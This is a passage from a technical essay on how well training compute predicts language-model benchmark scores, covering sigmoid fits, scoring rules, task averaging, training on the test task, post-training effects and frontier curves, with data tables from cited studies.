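ARC comes close to a natural experiment on difficulty, because its two parts contain the same kind of school science question and differ in whether simple programs could answer them. The fitted exponents are almost identical, at 0.184 and 0.186, but the ARC-Challenge curve starts at about a hundred times as much compute. Greater difficulty seems to have moved the curve to the right without changing its shape.

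Combining the two halves in equal parts would give a span of about 7.7 orders of magnitude, only slightly more than either has alone, because each span is already so long that a shift of two orders of magnitude adds little. These long spans suggest that the questions within each half also vary widely in difficulty.

The two programming tests show a similar shift. Scores start to rise above the floor at about 10²⁰ FLOP on HumanEval and about 10²² on LBPP, although the LBPP estimate is less reliable because the largest models scored only just above the floor.

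Variation in difficulty would also help explain why GSM8K scores rise so steeply. Its problems all take between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic, so they may become solvable at similar amounts of compute. TriviaQA's questions range from famous facts to obscure ones, and a model may need far more compute to retain the obscure ones.

This explanation is plausible but has not been confirmed by measurement. Training on mathematical text and the way evaluators score answers may also steepen the GSM8K curve. Krajewski and colleagues call the link between their law and the mix of question difficulties an open problem, and suggest studying it by dividing benchmarks by difficulty. If difficulty is the main cause, the curves for two-step and eight-step GSM8K problems should each be steeper than the curve for the whole test, and they should rise at different amounts of compute.

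### Wrong answer keys and the ceiling

If 5% of the answers in a benchmark's key are wrong, a model that always answers correctly scores 95%. A model that guesses on a four-choice test still scores 25%, because a random choice is as likely to match a wrong key as a right one. The errors therefore lower the ceiling but not the floor, which narrows the gap between them from 75 to 70 points and reduces the steepest slope by about 7%.

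The span stays at 4.39/b if researchers measure it to the true ceiling. If they assume a ceiling of 100%, they look for the compute at which scores reach 92.5%. That score is 96% of the way from the floor to the true ceiling, where the curve is flattest, so the apparent span rises 23% to 5.42/b. If the true ceiling were below 92.5%, scores would never reach that point and the span would be undefined.

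This may affect MMLU, where leading models levelled off at 86% to 87%. With a ceiling of 100%, a score of 86.5% is 82% of the way up from guessing. If the true ceiling were 90%, the same score would be 95% of the way up, and these models would have almost nothing left to gain.

Estimating the ceiling from the curve works only if some models score close to the ceiling. Krajewski and colleagues tried this for all twelve benchmarks, and the estimate stayed at 100% for seven of them. One of those seven was GSM8K, which is known to contain a few faulty problems. The best model in that fit solved only about 39% of GSM8K, so the scores carried almost no information about the top of the curve.

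The fitted ceiling for Winogrande was 78%, which Krajewski and colleagues consider unlikely to be correct. The HellaSwag estimate of 91% looks more reasonable because the models came closer to it. It probably refers to rescaled scores, which would make it about 93% on the ordinary scale. But people choose the right HellaSwag ending 95.6% of the time, so the true ceiling must be at least that high, and the fitted value is not a good measure of how many questions are faulty.

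### GPT-4 as an early test

The release of GPT-4 in 2023 gave an early test of curves fitted across model generations. Sigmoids fitted to the scores of GPT-3 and PaLM, a large Google model from 2022, covered more than 20 benchmarks. The horizontal axis was each model's estimated text-prediction loss, converted into an equivalent amount of training compute. OpenAI had published GPT-4 scores for only four of the benchmarks:

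| Benchmark | Main demand | GPT-4 compared with the curve |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | School science | Above |
| HellaSwag | Everyday plausibility | About the same |
| Winogrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | Below |
| DROP | Reading comprehension with arithmetic | Below |

GPT-4's average was close to the trend because the errors on individual benchmarks partly cancelled out. The match is slightly worse than it looks, because GPT-4's newer training methods and post-training should have lifted it above a curve based on older models.

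The match on HellaSwag is weak evidence that its curve was right, because all four benchmarks were almost saturated, and near the ceiling even a large error in the assumed compute hardly changes the predicted score. On a sigmoid spanning the 4.7 orders of magnitude of compute that the Apple runs suggest for HellaSwag, a model 95% of the way to the ceiling would score less than 4 points below the prediction if its compute were half the estimate. At the midpoint, the same error would make a difference of about 5 points, or about 9 on a curve as steep as GSM8K's.

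## How scoring rules and averaging over tasks change the fit

The rule that turns a model's output into a score and the number of separate tasks in the final average both affect how widely a benchmark's scores scatter, whatever skill it tests.

### From probabilities to right or wrong

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. On many multiple-choice benchmarks, the evaluator calculates the score from these probabilities and the model never writes an answer. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, divide the calculation into steps:

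1. Take the log-probability of the right answer, out of everything the model could write next.
2. Convert it into an ordinary probability.
3. Divide this by the total probability of the listed options, which gives the right answer's share.
4. Mark the question right if the right answer has the largest share, and wrong otherwise.

The wrong options enter at step 3. In this invented example, they reverse the result:

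| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 2% | 6% |
| Probability of the likeliest wrong option | 1% | 8% |
| Probability of the other two options together | 1% | 2% |
| Right answer's share of the listed options | 50% | 38% |
| Score | Right | Wrong |

A larger model can give the right answer three times the probability that a smaller model does and still get the question wrong, because the probability of one wrong option rose even more. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options typically rise together as compute grows. But among cases where the right answer had the same probability, the probability of the wrong options varied by many orders of magnitude.

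On a four-option question, the correct option always ranks first if its share is above 50% and never does if its share is below 25%. Between those values, whether it ranks first depends on how the rest is split among the wrong options. With a 40% share, it ranks first if the three wrong options have 20% each, but not if one of them has all 60%.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. The models had at most 13 billion parameters, and many were copies saved partway through training. For each question, the researchers calculated the correlation between compute and the models' results at each step. On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the result was the log-probability. Step 2 doesn't change the order of the models, so rank correlations stayed the same. At step 3, the proportion of questions above 0.75 fell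 to about 40%, and marking answers right or wrong reduced it further.

HellaSwag, ARC-Easy and the MMLU subjects showed a similar pattern. On MMLU's conceptual physics questions, the probability a model gave the right answer correlated only weakly with that answer's share of the probability given to all the listed options. But Pythia-12B's MMLU score of 26% is near chance, which suggests that many of these models were probably guessing, and this must account for some of the weak correlation. The ARC-Challenge result is more informative. Each correlation covers only one model family, so differences between developers can't explain the drop.

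Some of the drop in correlation at step 4 is arithmetical. Suppose a question switches from wrong to right at some level of compute and never switches back. If the models are evenly spaced along the logarithmic axis and half of them lie above the switch, the correlation is 0.87. If only a tenth do, it is 0.52. The correlation can therefore fall below 0.75 even when compute alone determines whether the answer is right. This doesn't apply to step 3, where the share can take any value between 0 and 1.

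Making a score smoother doesn't make it follow compute closely if it still depends on the wrong options. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between each option's share of the probability and its ideal value, which is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. It correlated with compute about as well as the right answer's share did, and much less well than the right answer's log-probability.

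### Single questions and whole benchmarks

These correlations are for single questions, but a benchmark score averages hundreds or thousands. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the fluctuations don't simply average out. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, the score changes only if one of them was competing with the right answer, so increases and decreases in the score needn't cancel.

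Even so, the averages can be quite regular. The law that Krajewski and colleagues fitted to the Apple models had a typical error of about 1 point on a group of multiple-choice benchmarks that included ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) compared 80 base models' MMLU scores with how well they compressed scientific papers and computer code, a measure of how well they predict that text. The rank correlation was −0.88 (95% confidence interval −0.94 to −0.78), which is negative because a lower compression figure is better. MMLU accuracy therefore follows text prediction closely, even though the wrong options affect every question.

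The two findings are compatible. If different questions switch from wrong to right at different amounts of compute, results on each question can look erratic while their average rises smoothly. If one developer's training text made the same kind of wrong answer more likely on many questions, the wrong options would add more scatter to a pooled fit, but neither study tests this.

The wrong options also matter more on some benchmarks than on others. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) examined how shrinking a model to save memory affects its accuracy and perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. The strength of the correlation between the two was 0.77 on HellaSwag, 0.68 on ARC-Easy, 0.62 on ARC-Challenge and 0.45 on Winogrande. The study's explanation is that the right HellaSwag ending is usually the more natural text, while a wrong answer to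 a science question can read just as fluently as the right one.

For Winogrande, it points to the removal of questions that surface patterns could answer. That can't be the whole explanation, because HellaSwag was also filtered to remove easily detected wrong endings. These correlations don't involve training compute, but they suggest one reason HellaSwag had smaller residuals than ARC-Challenge in the pool of 14 families.

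### Scoring only the right answer

Researchers can leave the wrong options out of the score by measuring only the probability of the right answer. Heineman and colleagues did this with bits per byte, which is the negative log-probability of the right answer divided by its length in bytes. They used small models to predict a 13-billion-parameter model's results, first with each benchmark's usual score and then with bits per byte. The table gives prediction errors as percentages of the actual value, and its last two columns give the ratio of spread to noise.

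| Benchmark | Error, usual score | Error, bits per byte | Spread/noise, usual score | Spread/noise, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 1.4% | 1.0% | 11.8 | 14.9 |
| ARC-Easy | 5.3% | 0.8% | 21.0 | 64.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 9.7% | 2.1% | 6.6 | 44.8 |
| MMLU | 4.3% | 0.4% | 9.8 | 35.9 |
| TriviaQA | 2.5% | 0.5% | 27.9 | 61.8 |
| GSM8K | 38.6% | 5.9% | 1.2 | 7.0 |

The errors in the two columns aren't fully comparable, because a measure that changes little between models is easy to predict to within a few per cent. The ratios of spread to noise don't have this problem, and they improve on all six benchmarks. The ratio improves least on HellaSwag, which fits the idea that its usual score already follows text prediction closely.

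Switching to bits per byte doesn't always reduce prediction error. On SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, the error rose from 7.6% to 27.8%. Bits per byte also measures something different from accuracy, since the probability a model gives the right answer can rise while a wrong answer remains more probable.

### Exact answers after several steps

GSM8K has no listed options. The evaluator compares the model's final number with the answer key, so one mistake anywhere in the calculation usually makes the whole answer wrong. If a problem takes five steps and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of a correct answer is p⁵:

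| Success rate per step | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 60% | 8% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 95% | 77% |
| 99% | 95% |

This assumes that steps succeed or fail independently and that the model never corrects a mistake, neither of which is quite true. Mistakes tend to cluster in hard problems, which raises the overall score. If the success rate per step is 95% on half of the problems and 65% on the other half, the average is 80%, but the model solves 44% of the problems instead of 33%.

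The rule magnifies differences between models in the middle of the benchmark's score range. If two developers use the same compute, but one's model succeeds at 88% of steps and the other's at 92%, the models score 53% and 66%, so a gap of 4 points per step becomes 13 points on the benchmark. For models that succeed at 48% and 52% of steps, the scores are 3% and 4%, so the same gap shrinks to about 1 point.

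Exact-answer scoring therefore makes the curve steeper and the residuals larger in percentage points. But it magnifies the effects of compute and of everything else by about the same factor, so it shouldn't lower R² much. This agrees with the Apple results, where GSM8K had the largest prediction error in percentage points, but its error relative to the rise in its scores was only slightly larger than that of the recall tests.

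TriviaQA also requires the model to write its own answer, but its prediction error in Heineman and colleagues' test was only 2.5%. Its answers are usually a name or a short phrase, with no calculation to get wrong. The comparison with GSM8K is uneven, however, because the small models used for the predictions scored close to zero on GSM8K.

### Averaging over tasks

BIG-Bench Hard averages 23 tasks and MMLU covers 57 subjects. When a model scores above the curve on one task and below it on another, the errors partly cancel. If each task has residuals of typical size σ, and the residuals on any two tasks have a correlation of ρ, the average of n tasks has residuals of typical size:

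σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

With 23 tasks, residuals of 15 points and a correlation of 0.2, this is 15 × √(5.4 / 23) = 7.3 points. The result depends much more on the correlation than on the number of tasks:

| Correlation between task residuals | Average of 23 tasks | Average of 57 subjects | Limit for very many tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 points | 2.0 points | 0 points |
| 0.2 | 7.3 points | 6.9 points | 6.7 points |
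| 0.48 | 10.6 points | 10.5 points | 10.4 points |

The last row uses a measured correlation. Kearns fitted a sigmoid to the scores of 4,395 models on each of 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, with the number of parameters as the predictor instead of compute. The residuals had an average rank correlation of 0.48 between tasks. At that correlation, averaging 23 tasks reduces the scatter only as much as averaging two tasks with uncorrelated residuals would.

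A correlation this high means that a model that scores well for its size on one task usually scores well on the others too. Better training text and better post-training could each cause this. The models Kearns studied come from the Hugging Face leaderboard, which includes many small developers and modified versions of models, so the correlation could be lower among models from a few major developers.

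Averaging therefore removes task-specific scatter but leaves differences between developers that affect all tasks. This would explain why MMLU, which averages over 57 subjects, had the largest typical error when the 14 families were pooled, yet its scores lay so close to a line within the Qwen1.5 family.

Averaging over tasks can raise R² considerably. For single tasks, R² in Kearns's data ranged from 0.12 to 0.52. If it were 0.3 on every task and scores on all tasks rose equally fast with compute, the average of 23 tasks would have an R² of 0.46 if the residuals correlated at 0.48, or 0.65 if they correlated at 0.2. A benchmark made of many tasks can therefore appear to follow compute more closely than a single-task benchmark, even if its individual tasks do not.

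Heineman and colleagues predicted the average of 19 knowledge benchmarks with an error of only 0.8%, but their error for the average of six mathematics benchmarks was 46%, higher than for GSM8K alone. Small models score near the floor on most mathematics tests, and averaging doesn't help when the predictions are wrong for the same reason.

Evaluators also must decide how much to weight each task. Two BIG-Bench Hard tasks come in three versions and have 750 questions each, while the others have at most 250. Those two make up 23% of the questions but only 9% of the score if every task counts equally. On MMLU, professional law has 1,534 questions, or 11% of the test, but makes up less than 2% of the score if every subject counts equally. Pooling scores that use different weights adds some scatter.

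### Early attempts to predict single tasks

*Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, an online analysis from 2022, tested whether the individual tasks that improved most between a small and a medium-sized model also improved most between the medium-sized and a large one. For Google's PaLM, the gains from 8 to 62 billion parameters explained almost none of the variation in the gains from 62 to 540 billion (R² = 0.04). The same was true of DeepMind's Gopher on both BIG-bench and MMLU.

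Readers objected that the scores were noisy and that each comparison covered only a small range of model sizes. Many tasks had only about 100 questions. The author replied that noise alone should produce a negative correlation between successive gains, not zero. If the medium-sized model scores 5 points too high by luck, the gain from small to medium is 5 points too large and the gain from medium to large is 5 points too small. Pure noise would give a correlation of −0.5.

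That reply is correct, but noise may not be the only influence. Noise lowers the correlation, but it rises when tasks improve steadily at different rates. S-shaped curves can also lower it, because a task that has just reached its ceiling has little left to gain and a task still at the floor may be about to rise. The author thought these effects were unlikely to cancel every time. Still, a correlation near zero is weak evidence that the underlying curves are irregular.

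A year later, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, reached a more favourable conclusion from 56,143 BIG-bench results. They trained a small neural network to predict a score from the model's family, the parameter count, the task and the number of worked examples in the prompt. On randomly chosen results that the network hadn't seen, R² was above 0.95 and the typical error was below 5 points. R² fell to 0.86 in a harder test, where the network had seen none of a family's results on the tasks it had to predict.

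These figures are consistent with the 2022 analysis, because predicting a score is easier than predicting a gain. BIG-bench tasks differ greatly in difficulty, so knowing which task a score comes from probably accounts for much of the R². In the random test, the network's training data often included the same model's score on the same task with a different number of examples. Ye and colleagues also found that larger models' scores were harder to predict, and their main tests didn't require predictions beyond the model sizes in the data.

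In their results, the five most predictable tasks involved both recall and reasoning, contrary to what the common explanation would suggest. One tested facts from Wikidata, an online database, and another tested modified arithmetic, where scores jump suddenly once models are large enough. The network could predict the jump because it had been trained on other results with similar jumps.

Ye and colleagues also tested how well scores on BIG-Bench Hard predict a new model family's scores on the rest of BIG-bench. Sixteen tasks chosen at random predicted them just as well, and so did a set of eight found by searching. BIG-Bench Hard consists of tasks chosen for their difficulty, not to represent the whole collection, so a curve fitted to it is weak evidence about BIG-bench in general.

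### Written-out reasoning on BIG-Bench Hard

According to *Watch Your Steps* (2024), about half of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks are algorithmic, and a short program can solve them. Kazemi and colleagues list eleven skills the benchmark requires, including arithmetic, spatial understanding, causal understanding and humour.

The two main ways to run the benchmark are direct prompting, where the model must answer immediately, and chain-of-thought prompting, where it sees three worked examples and writes out its reasoning before answering. The choice matters most on algorithmic tasks, because chain-of-thought prompting lets the model write down intermediate results.

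Kearns's data come from direct prompting, and the model's answer is the option letter it gives the highest probability. Parameter count explained the least variance in scores on "web of lies" (R² = 0.12), which asks whether someone is telling the truth, given a chain of statements about who lies. It explained the most on "ruin names" (R² = 0.52), which asks for the funniest small change to the name of a band or film. A model that cannot write out the steps may be close to guessing on "web of lies" at almost any size, so the low R² may reflect the prompting method as much as the skill being tested.

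Writing out the reasoning before answering, known as chain of thought, doesn't help every model. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that it lowered Flan-PaLM's scores on many BIG-Bench Hard tasks at 8 and 62 billion parameters and raised them on only a few. Flan-PaLM is a version of PaLM trained to follow instructions. The scores probably fell because smaller models make more mistakes per step, and a mistake in the written reasoning can lead to a wrong answer where the model would have been right answering directly. If larger models gain from chain of thought while smaller ones lose, chain-of-thought scores will rise more steeply with scale than direct scores.

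The same change in training can also affect scores from the two prompts differently. In the symbol tuning experiment, Flan-PaLM received extra training on examples whose labels had been replaced with arbitrary words or numbers. This hardly changed the 8-billion-parameter model's direct score on BIG-Bench Hard but substantially lowered its chain-of-thought score. Whether the model lies above or below the curve could therefore depend on the prompt.

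Pooling scores from both prompts adds scatter unrelated to compute. Suppose the typical error is 5 points when each prompt is fitted separately, chain-of-thought scores are 10 points higher, and half of the models are tested with each prompt. A single curve would run midway between the two groups, 5 points from each, and the typical error would rise to √(5² + 5²) = 7.1 points. If evaluators mostly use chain-of-thought prompting for newer and larger models, some of the 10-point difference will instead make the slope steeper and look like an effect of compute.

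## Why mathematics and multi-step reasoning scores scatter

Mathematics scores scatter more than scores on other multi-step reasoning tests. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, lists results for 22 chat models with compute estimates between 1.2 × 10²² and 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Straight lines fitted to their scores give:

| Benchmark | R² | Typical error | Rank correlation with compute |
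|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.91 | 5.9 points | 0.95 |
| MMLU | 0.90 | 5.5 points | 0.95 |
| GSM8K | 0.69 | 13.5 points | 0.88 |
| MATH | 0.62 | 15.3 points | 0.84 |

All four lines rise by 20 to 25 points per tenfold increase in compute, so differences in slope can't explain the differences in R². GSM8K's R² is lower partly because its scores level off among the larger models, but its rank correlation is also lower. BIG-Bench Hard mainly tests multi-step reasoning, yet its scores follow compute as closely as MMLU's do, helped by averaging over 23 tasks. The common explanation therefore seems to fit mathematics better than reasoning in general.

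Models trained with almost the same compute can have very different mathematics scores. Google's Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 3 27B used 2.1 and 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, respectively. Gemma 3 27B scores 11 points higher on both MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, but 41 points higher on MATH. Even Gemma 3 1B, trained with less than a hundredth of the compute, scores higher on MATH than Gemma 2 27B (40% versus 35%). But it scores 46 points lower on GSM8K, which has easier problems, so the way these models format their answers may also affect the results.

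### Mathematics in the training text

Developers can change the share of mathematics in the training text without changing training compute. In the Apple experiment, models trained only on ordinary web pages solved hardly any GSM8K problems.

Many developers now add mathematics in a short stage near the end of pretraining. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a stage of 100 billion tokens, 10.7% of them from a single collection of synthetic mathematics. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the whole stage takes about 6 × 7 billion × 100 billion = 4.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is about 2% of the compute used to train OLMo 2 7B, an earlier model of similar size, and would be too small to see on a logarithmic axis.

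The OLMo 2 team also used a late stage of training to improve the model's mathematics, after seeing poor results at the end of the main pretraining stage. They used 200 of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems to guide their choice of data and reported scores on the other 1,119. The table compares OLMo 2 7B with two base models trained with similar amounts of compute.

| Base model | Training compute (FLOP) | GSM8K | MMLU | HellaSwag | TriviaQA |
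|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 1.6 × 10²³ | 28.1% | 55.7% | 83.9% | 81.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.8 × 10²³ | 67.5% | 63.7% | 83.8% | 78.0% |
| MAP-Neo 7B | 2.1 × 10²³ | 12.5% | 58.0% | 72.8% | 65.1% |

The scores differ by 55 points on GSM8K, but by only 8 on MMLU, 11 on HellaSwag and 16 on TriviaQA.

Across all 18 base models with compute estimates, the typical error is 15 points on GSM8K, 9 on MMLU and 6 on TriviaQA. But GSM8K scores rise more steeply with compute, so the R² values are similar, at 0.68, 0.71 and 0.61. The large gap in R² appears only among the chat models, which suggests that post-training is part of the reason for it, although the two pools contain different models. The base model figures use 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Qwen 2.5 32B because the 1.6 × 10²⁴ in the base model table appears to be the 14B model's figure, copied by mistake.

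### Practice on the test task

A model can also improve on a benchmark by training on the same kind of question, without seeing any of the test questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) calls this "training on the test task". Developers do this when, for example, they add question-and-answer data to pretraining or choose their data mixture by its benchmark results.

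The researchers tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They compared models trained before and after November 2023, about when developers began to describe such practices in their reports. For each benchmark they fitted this formula:

S = f + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

Here f is the guessing rate, c is the point on the log-compute axis where scores start to rise, and α is the slope after that point. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. The lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

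The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data before testing it again. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 mathematics examples, or 200 million tokens. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on the mathematics set for three passes would take about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 0.03% of the training compute of Llama 2 7B.

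After this tuning, the newer models' lead disappeared on both benchmarks. Older models gained far more from it, often rising from chance-level scores to well above chance. Model rankings changed by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K and 4.8 on MMLU.

In a second experiment, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tuned only some of the older models. These gained a lead over the untuned ones similar to the lead newer models had. Tuning all the models removed it. This is good evidence that practice can produce gaps of this size, though it doesn't show how much practice each newer model had received.

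MMLU scores followed training compute much more closely after tuning on 64,000 practice examples. Among the older models, the R² of a straight-line fit to log compute rose from 0.63 to 0.95. Scores also began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP instead of 10²².

These results suggest that recall and reasoning benchmarks don't divide cleanly, because differences in training clearly affected MMLU scores too. But the practice seems to have taught models how to answer multiple-choice questions rather than new facts. Models normally answer MMLU questions by giving the letter of one of four listed options. When the researchers instead compared the probabilities the models assigned to the answers themselves, the newer models had no significant lead, even without tuning.

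ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag showed the same effect in reverse. Evaluators normally score them by the probability a model gives each full answer, and newer models had no significant lead under that format. When the researchers rewrote the questions with lettered options, newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU. Knowledge may therefore follow compute fairly closely even when scores on a knowledge test don't.

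Tuning tightened the relationship between compute and scores less on GSM8K than on MMLU. In a fit to all 56 tuned models that allowed the slope to change at 10²² and 10²³ FLOP, R² was 0.93 for MMLU and 0.76 for GSM8K. Tuning removed the average difference between older and newer models, but much of the scatter among individual models remained. Tuning models equally doesn't make up for differences in how much mathematics their pretraining data contained, and exact-answer scoring magnifies the differences that remain.

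The researchers also tested the tuned models on newer benchmarks. The table gives the newer models' lead before tuning as a share of the gap between the best and worst models, which makes easy and hard benchmarks more comparable.

| Benchmark | Lead before tuning, as a share of the range | Effect of tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 25% | Lead disappeared |
| MMLU | 15% | Lead disappeared |
| GPQA | 15% | Lead disappeared |
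| MMLU-Pro | 14% | Lead fell by 19% |
| MATH Level 5 | 10% | Lead fell by 33% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 10% | Lead fell by 40% and was no longer significant |

MATH and BIG-Bench Hard are at the bottom, below three benchmarks that rely heavily on knowledge. They would be near the top if recent training methods had mainly improved multi-step reasoning. The practice questions also matched some tests poorly. For example, most had four options, whereas MMLU-Pro has up to ten. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the remaining lead fell from 2.4 to 1.6 points and was no longer significant.

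It is hard to separate training for a mathematics test from learning mathematics. A model trained on 600,000 worked examples is probably better at school mathematics in general, not just at GSM8K. The experiment shows that a small amount of suitable data can change scores a great deal, but it does not show that the newer models' higher scores overstate their mathematical ability.

### Post-training and longer answers

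Two post-training methods suit mathematics particularly well. In distillation, a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, and the 6ND formula doesn't include the stronger model's compute. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and receives a reward when it succeeds. Reliable rewards are plentiful in mathematics because a program can check a numerical answer with little compute.

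These pairs of chat models from *2 OLMo 2 Furious* have the same listed compute:

| Model | MATH | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 77.9% | 87.5% | 82.3% | 84.7% |
| QwQ 32B | 98.1% | 95.5% | 89.6% | 88.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.2% | 94.5% | 83.0% | 85.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.8% | 93.6% | 85.8% | 85.9% |

QwQ, Alibaba's reasoning model, scores 20 points higher than Qwen 2.5 on MATH but only 4 points higher on MMLU. Llama 3.3 scores 16 points higher than Llama 3.1 on MATH but less than 1 point higher on MMLU. GSM8K scores change less than MATH scores because these models were already close to the maximum on GSM8K.

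Post-training can also bring models' scores closer together. The base version of Qwen 2.5 7B scores 25 points higher on GSM8K than the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which used similar training compute. The gap between the chat versions is less than half a point. On the harder MATH problems, however, the chat version of Qwen is still 27 points ahead.

Reasoning models also write much longer answers, working through a problem before they commit to a solution. This takes more computation each time someone uses the model, but it doesn't count as training compute. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) expresses the combined benefit of reasoning training and longer answers as an equivalent increase in pretraining compute:

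1. Fit a sigmoid to the scores of ordinary models from one developer, such as OpenAI's GPT series.
2. Find the pretraining compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score.
3. Divide this by the compute of the ordinary model from which the developer probably made the reasoning model.

On GPQA Diamond, OpenAI's o1 scored as well as the curve predicts for a model with about 9 times the compute of GPT-4o. Across GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5 and a mock version of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the central estimate of this equivalent compute gain was about tenfold, and estimates ranged from no gain to a hundredfold. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to training compute.

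If a reasoning model used 1.2 times as much compute as an ordinary model but performed as if it had used 10 times as much, it would score about 16 points above Epoch AI's trend on MATH Level 5 and 11 points above its trend on GPQA Diamond. Pooling reasoning models with ordinary ones therefore adds scatter to the scores on both benchmarks.

Epoch AI used Anthropic's Claude models to separate the effects of training and answer length, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking. With extended thinking, the model wrote 10 to 20 times as much. Training and longer answers contributed about equally to the total gain, so if that gain is tenfold, each accounts for roughly a factor of three. With the largest thinking budget, the gain was four times as large on the mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond.

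These estimates are rough because Epoch AI had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model was based on, and it had few models to fit the curves to. The benefit clearly extends beyond mathematics, though. Reasoning raised scores by more than 5 points on most of the benchmarks that Epoch AI checked, and only about 10% showed essentially no improvement.

### The highest scores attainable at each level of compute

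Researchers can fit a curve near the top of the scores instead of through the middle. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* to estimate the score a developer can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute and good post-training. They used about 5,000 existing results, mostly from Hugging Face's leaderboards, and tested another 2,400 models themselves.

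For each benchmark, they fitted a sigmoid to the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute. The fitting method penalises the curve 49 times as heavily for lying below a model's score as for lying the same distance above it, so about 2% of models score above the curve. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the curve was at 70% on BIG-Bench Hard, 56% on MMLU-Pro, 54% on MATH Level 5 and 42% on GPQA.

To see whether the boundary moved, the researchers divided the leaderboard models into four periods: up to June 2024, July to September, October to December, and January to March 2025. They fitted the curve to one period and tested it on the next. On BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the share of newer models at or below the old curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH Level 5, more than the intended 2% of newer models scored above the old curve, especially in the earliest comparison.

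The 2% refers to the share of models, not to their scores. If the share at or below the curve is 2 points too low, 4% of models beat the curve instead of 2%, and they could beat it by any margin. The test is also lenient, since a flat line that ignored compute missed the target by an average of 3.6 points over six benchmarks, compared with 2.2 for the sigmoid. The stability of the four boundaries is therefore weaker evidence that compute matters than it first appears.

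The additional models, released up to March 2026, gave a similar result. The best scores on most benchmarks were still below the old boundaries, but some newer models, mainly those trained with the most compute, exceeded the MATH boundary.

#### Scatter below a stable boundary

A boundary can be stable even when many models score far below it. Suppose that 100 models have the same compute and the boundary is at 50% on two benchmarks. The 98 models below the boundary are spread evenly between 45% and 50% on the first benchmark, and between 10% and 50% on the second. The standard deviation of those scores is 1.4 points on the first and 11.5 on the second, so a typical model's score is harder to predict on the second, even if the boundary stays in place for years.

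An extreme case comes from models built on Llama 3.2 1B, which are all plotted at the same compute. One of them, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard and 48% on MATH Level 5, while the next best scored 36% and 8%. Zhang and colleagues didn't investigate the cause, but they used the 98th percentile instead of the highest score because of results like this.

How far base models score below the boundary is a better guide to scatter. On MMLU-Pro, base models already scored close to the boundary, so post-training could add little. On MATH Level 5, they scored far below it, and a model's score depended heavily on how well its developer had post-trained it. Post-training also added little on BIG-Bench Hard and MuSR, although both test multi-step reasoning. Among the 22 chat models, mathematics scores likewise scattered widely, while BIG-Bench Hard scores didn't.

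#### The rise for 13-billion-parameter models

The researchers also fitted the 98th percentile as a function of parameter count and release date. The table gives the fitted values for a 13-billion-parameter model at the earliest and latest dates in the data.

| Benchmark | Earliest date | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 3% | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro | 15% | 52% |

After allowing for guessing, the MMLU-Pro boundary rose from about 5% to 46% of the range between floor and ceiling. The MATH boundary covered almost all of that range.

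These models have the same number of parameters, but the newer ones used more compute because developers now train on more text. Llama 2 13B used 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, and Qwen 2.5 14B used ten times as much. At Epoch AI's slope, a tenfold increase in compute corresponds to 17 points on MATH Level 5, which would account for less than a fifth of the 91-point rise.

Model size hasn't stopped mattering in mathematics. The fit measures the effect of size in log-odds, and by the latest date that effect was larger on MATH (0.76) than on MMLU-Pro (0.47). If the formula uses natural logarithms, the fitted boundaries are:

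| Parameters | MATH Level 5 | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 73% | 27% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 52% |
| 130 billion | 99% | 76% |

Going from 13 to 130 billion parameters adds only 5 points on MATH because the 13-billion-parameter models are already near the ceiling. Going from 1.3 to 13 billion adds 21 points, almost as many as the same increase adds on MMLU-Pro.

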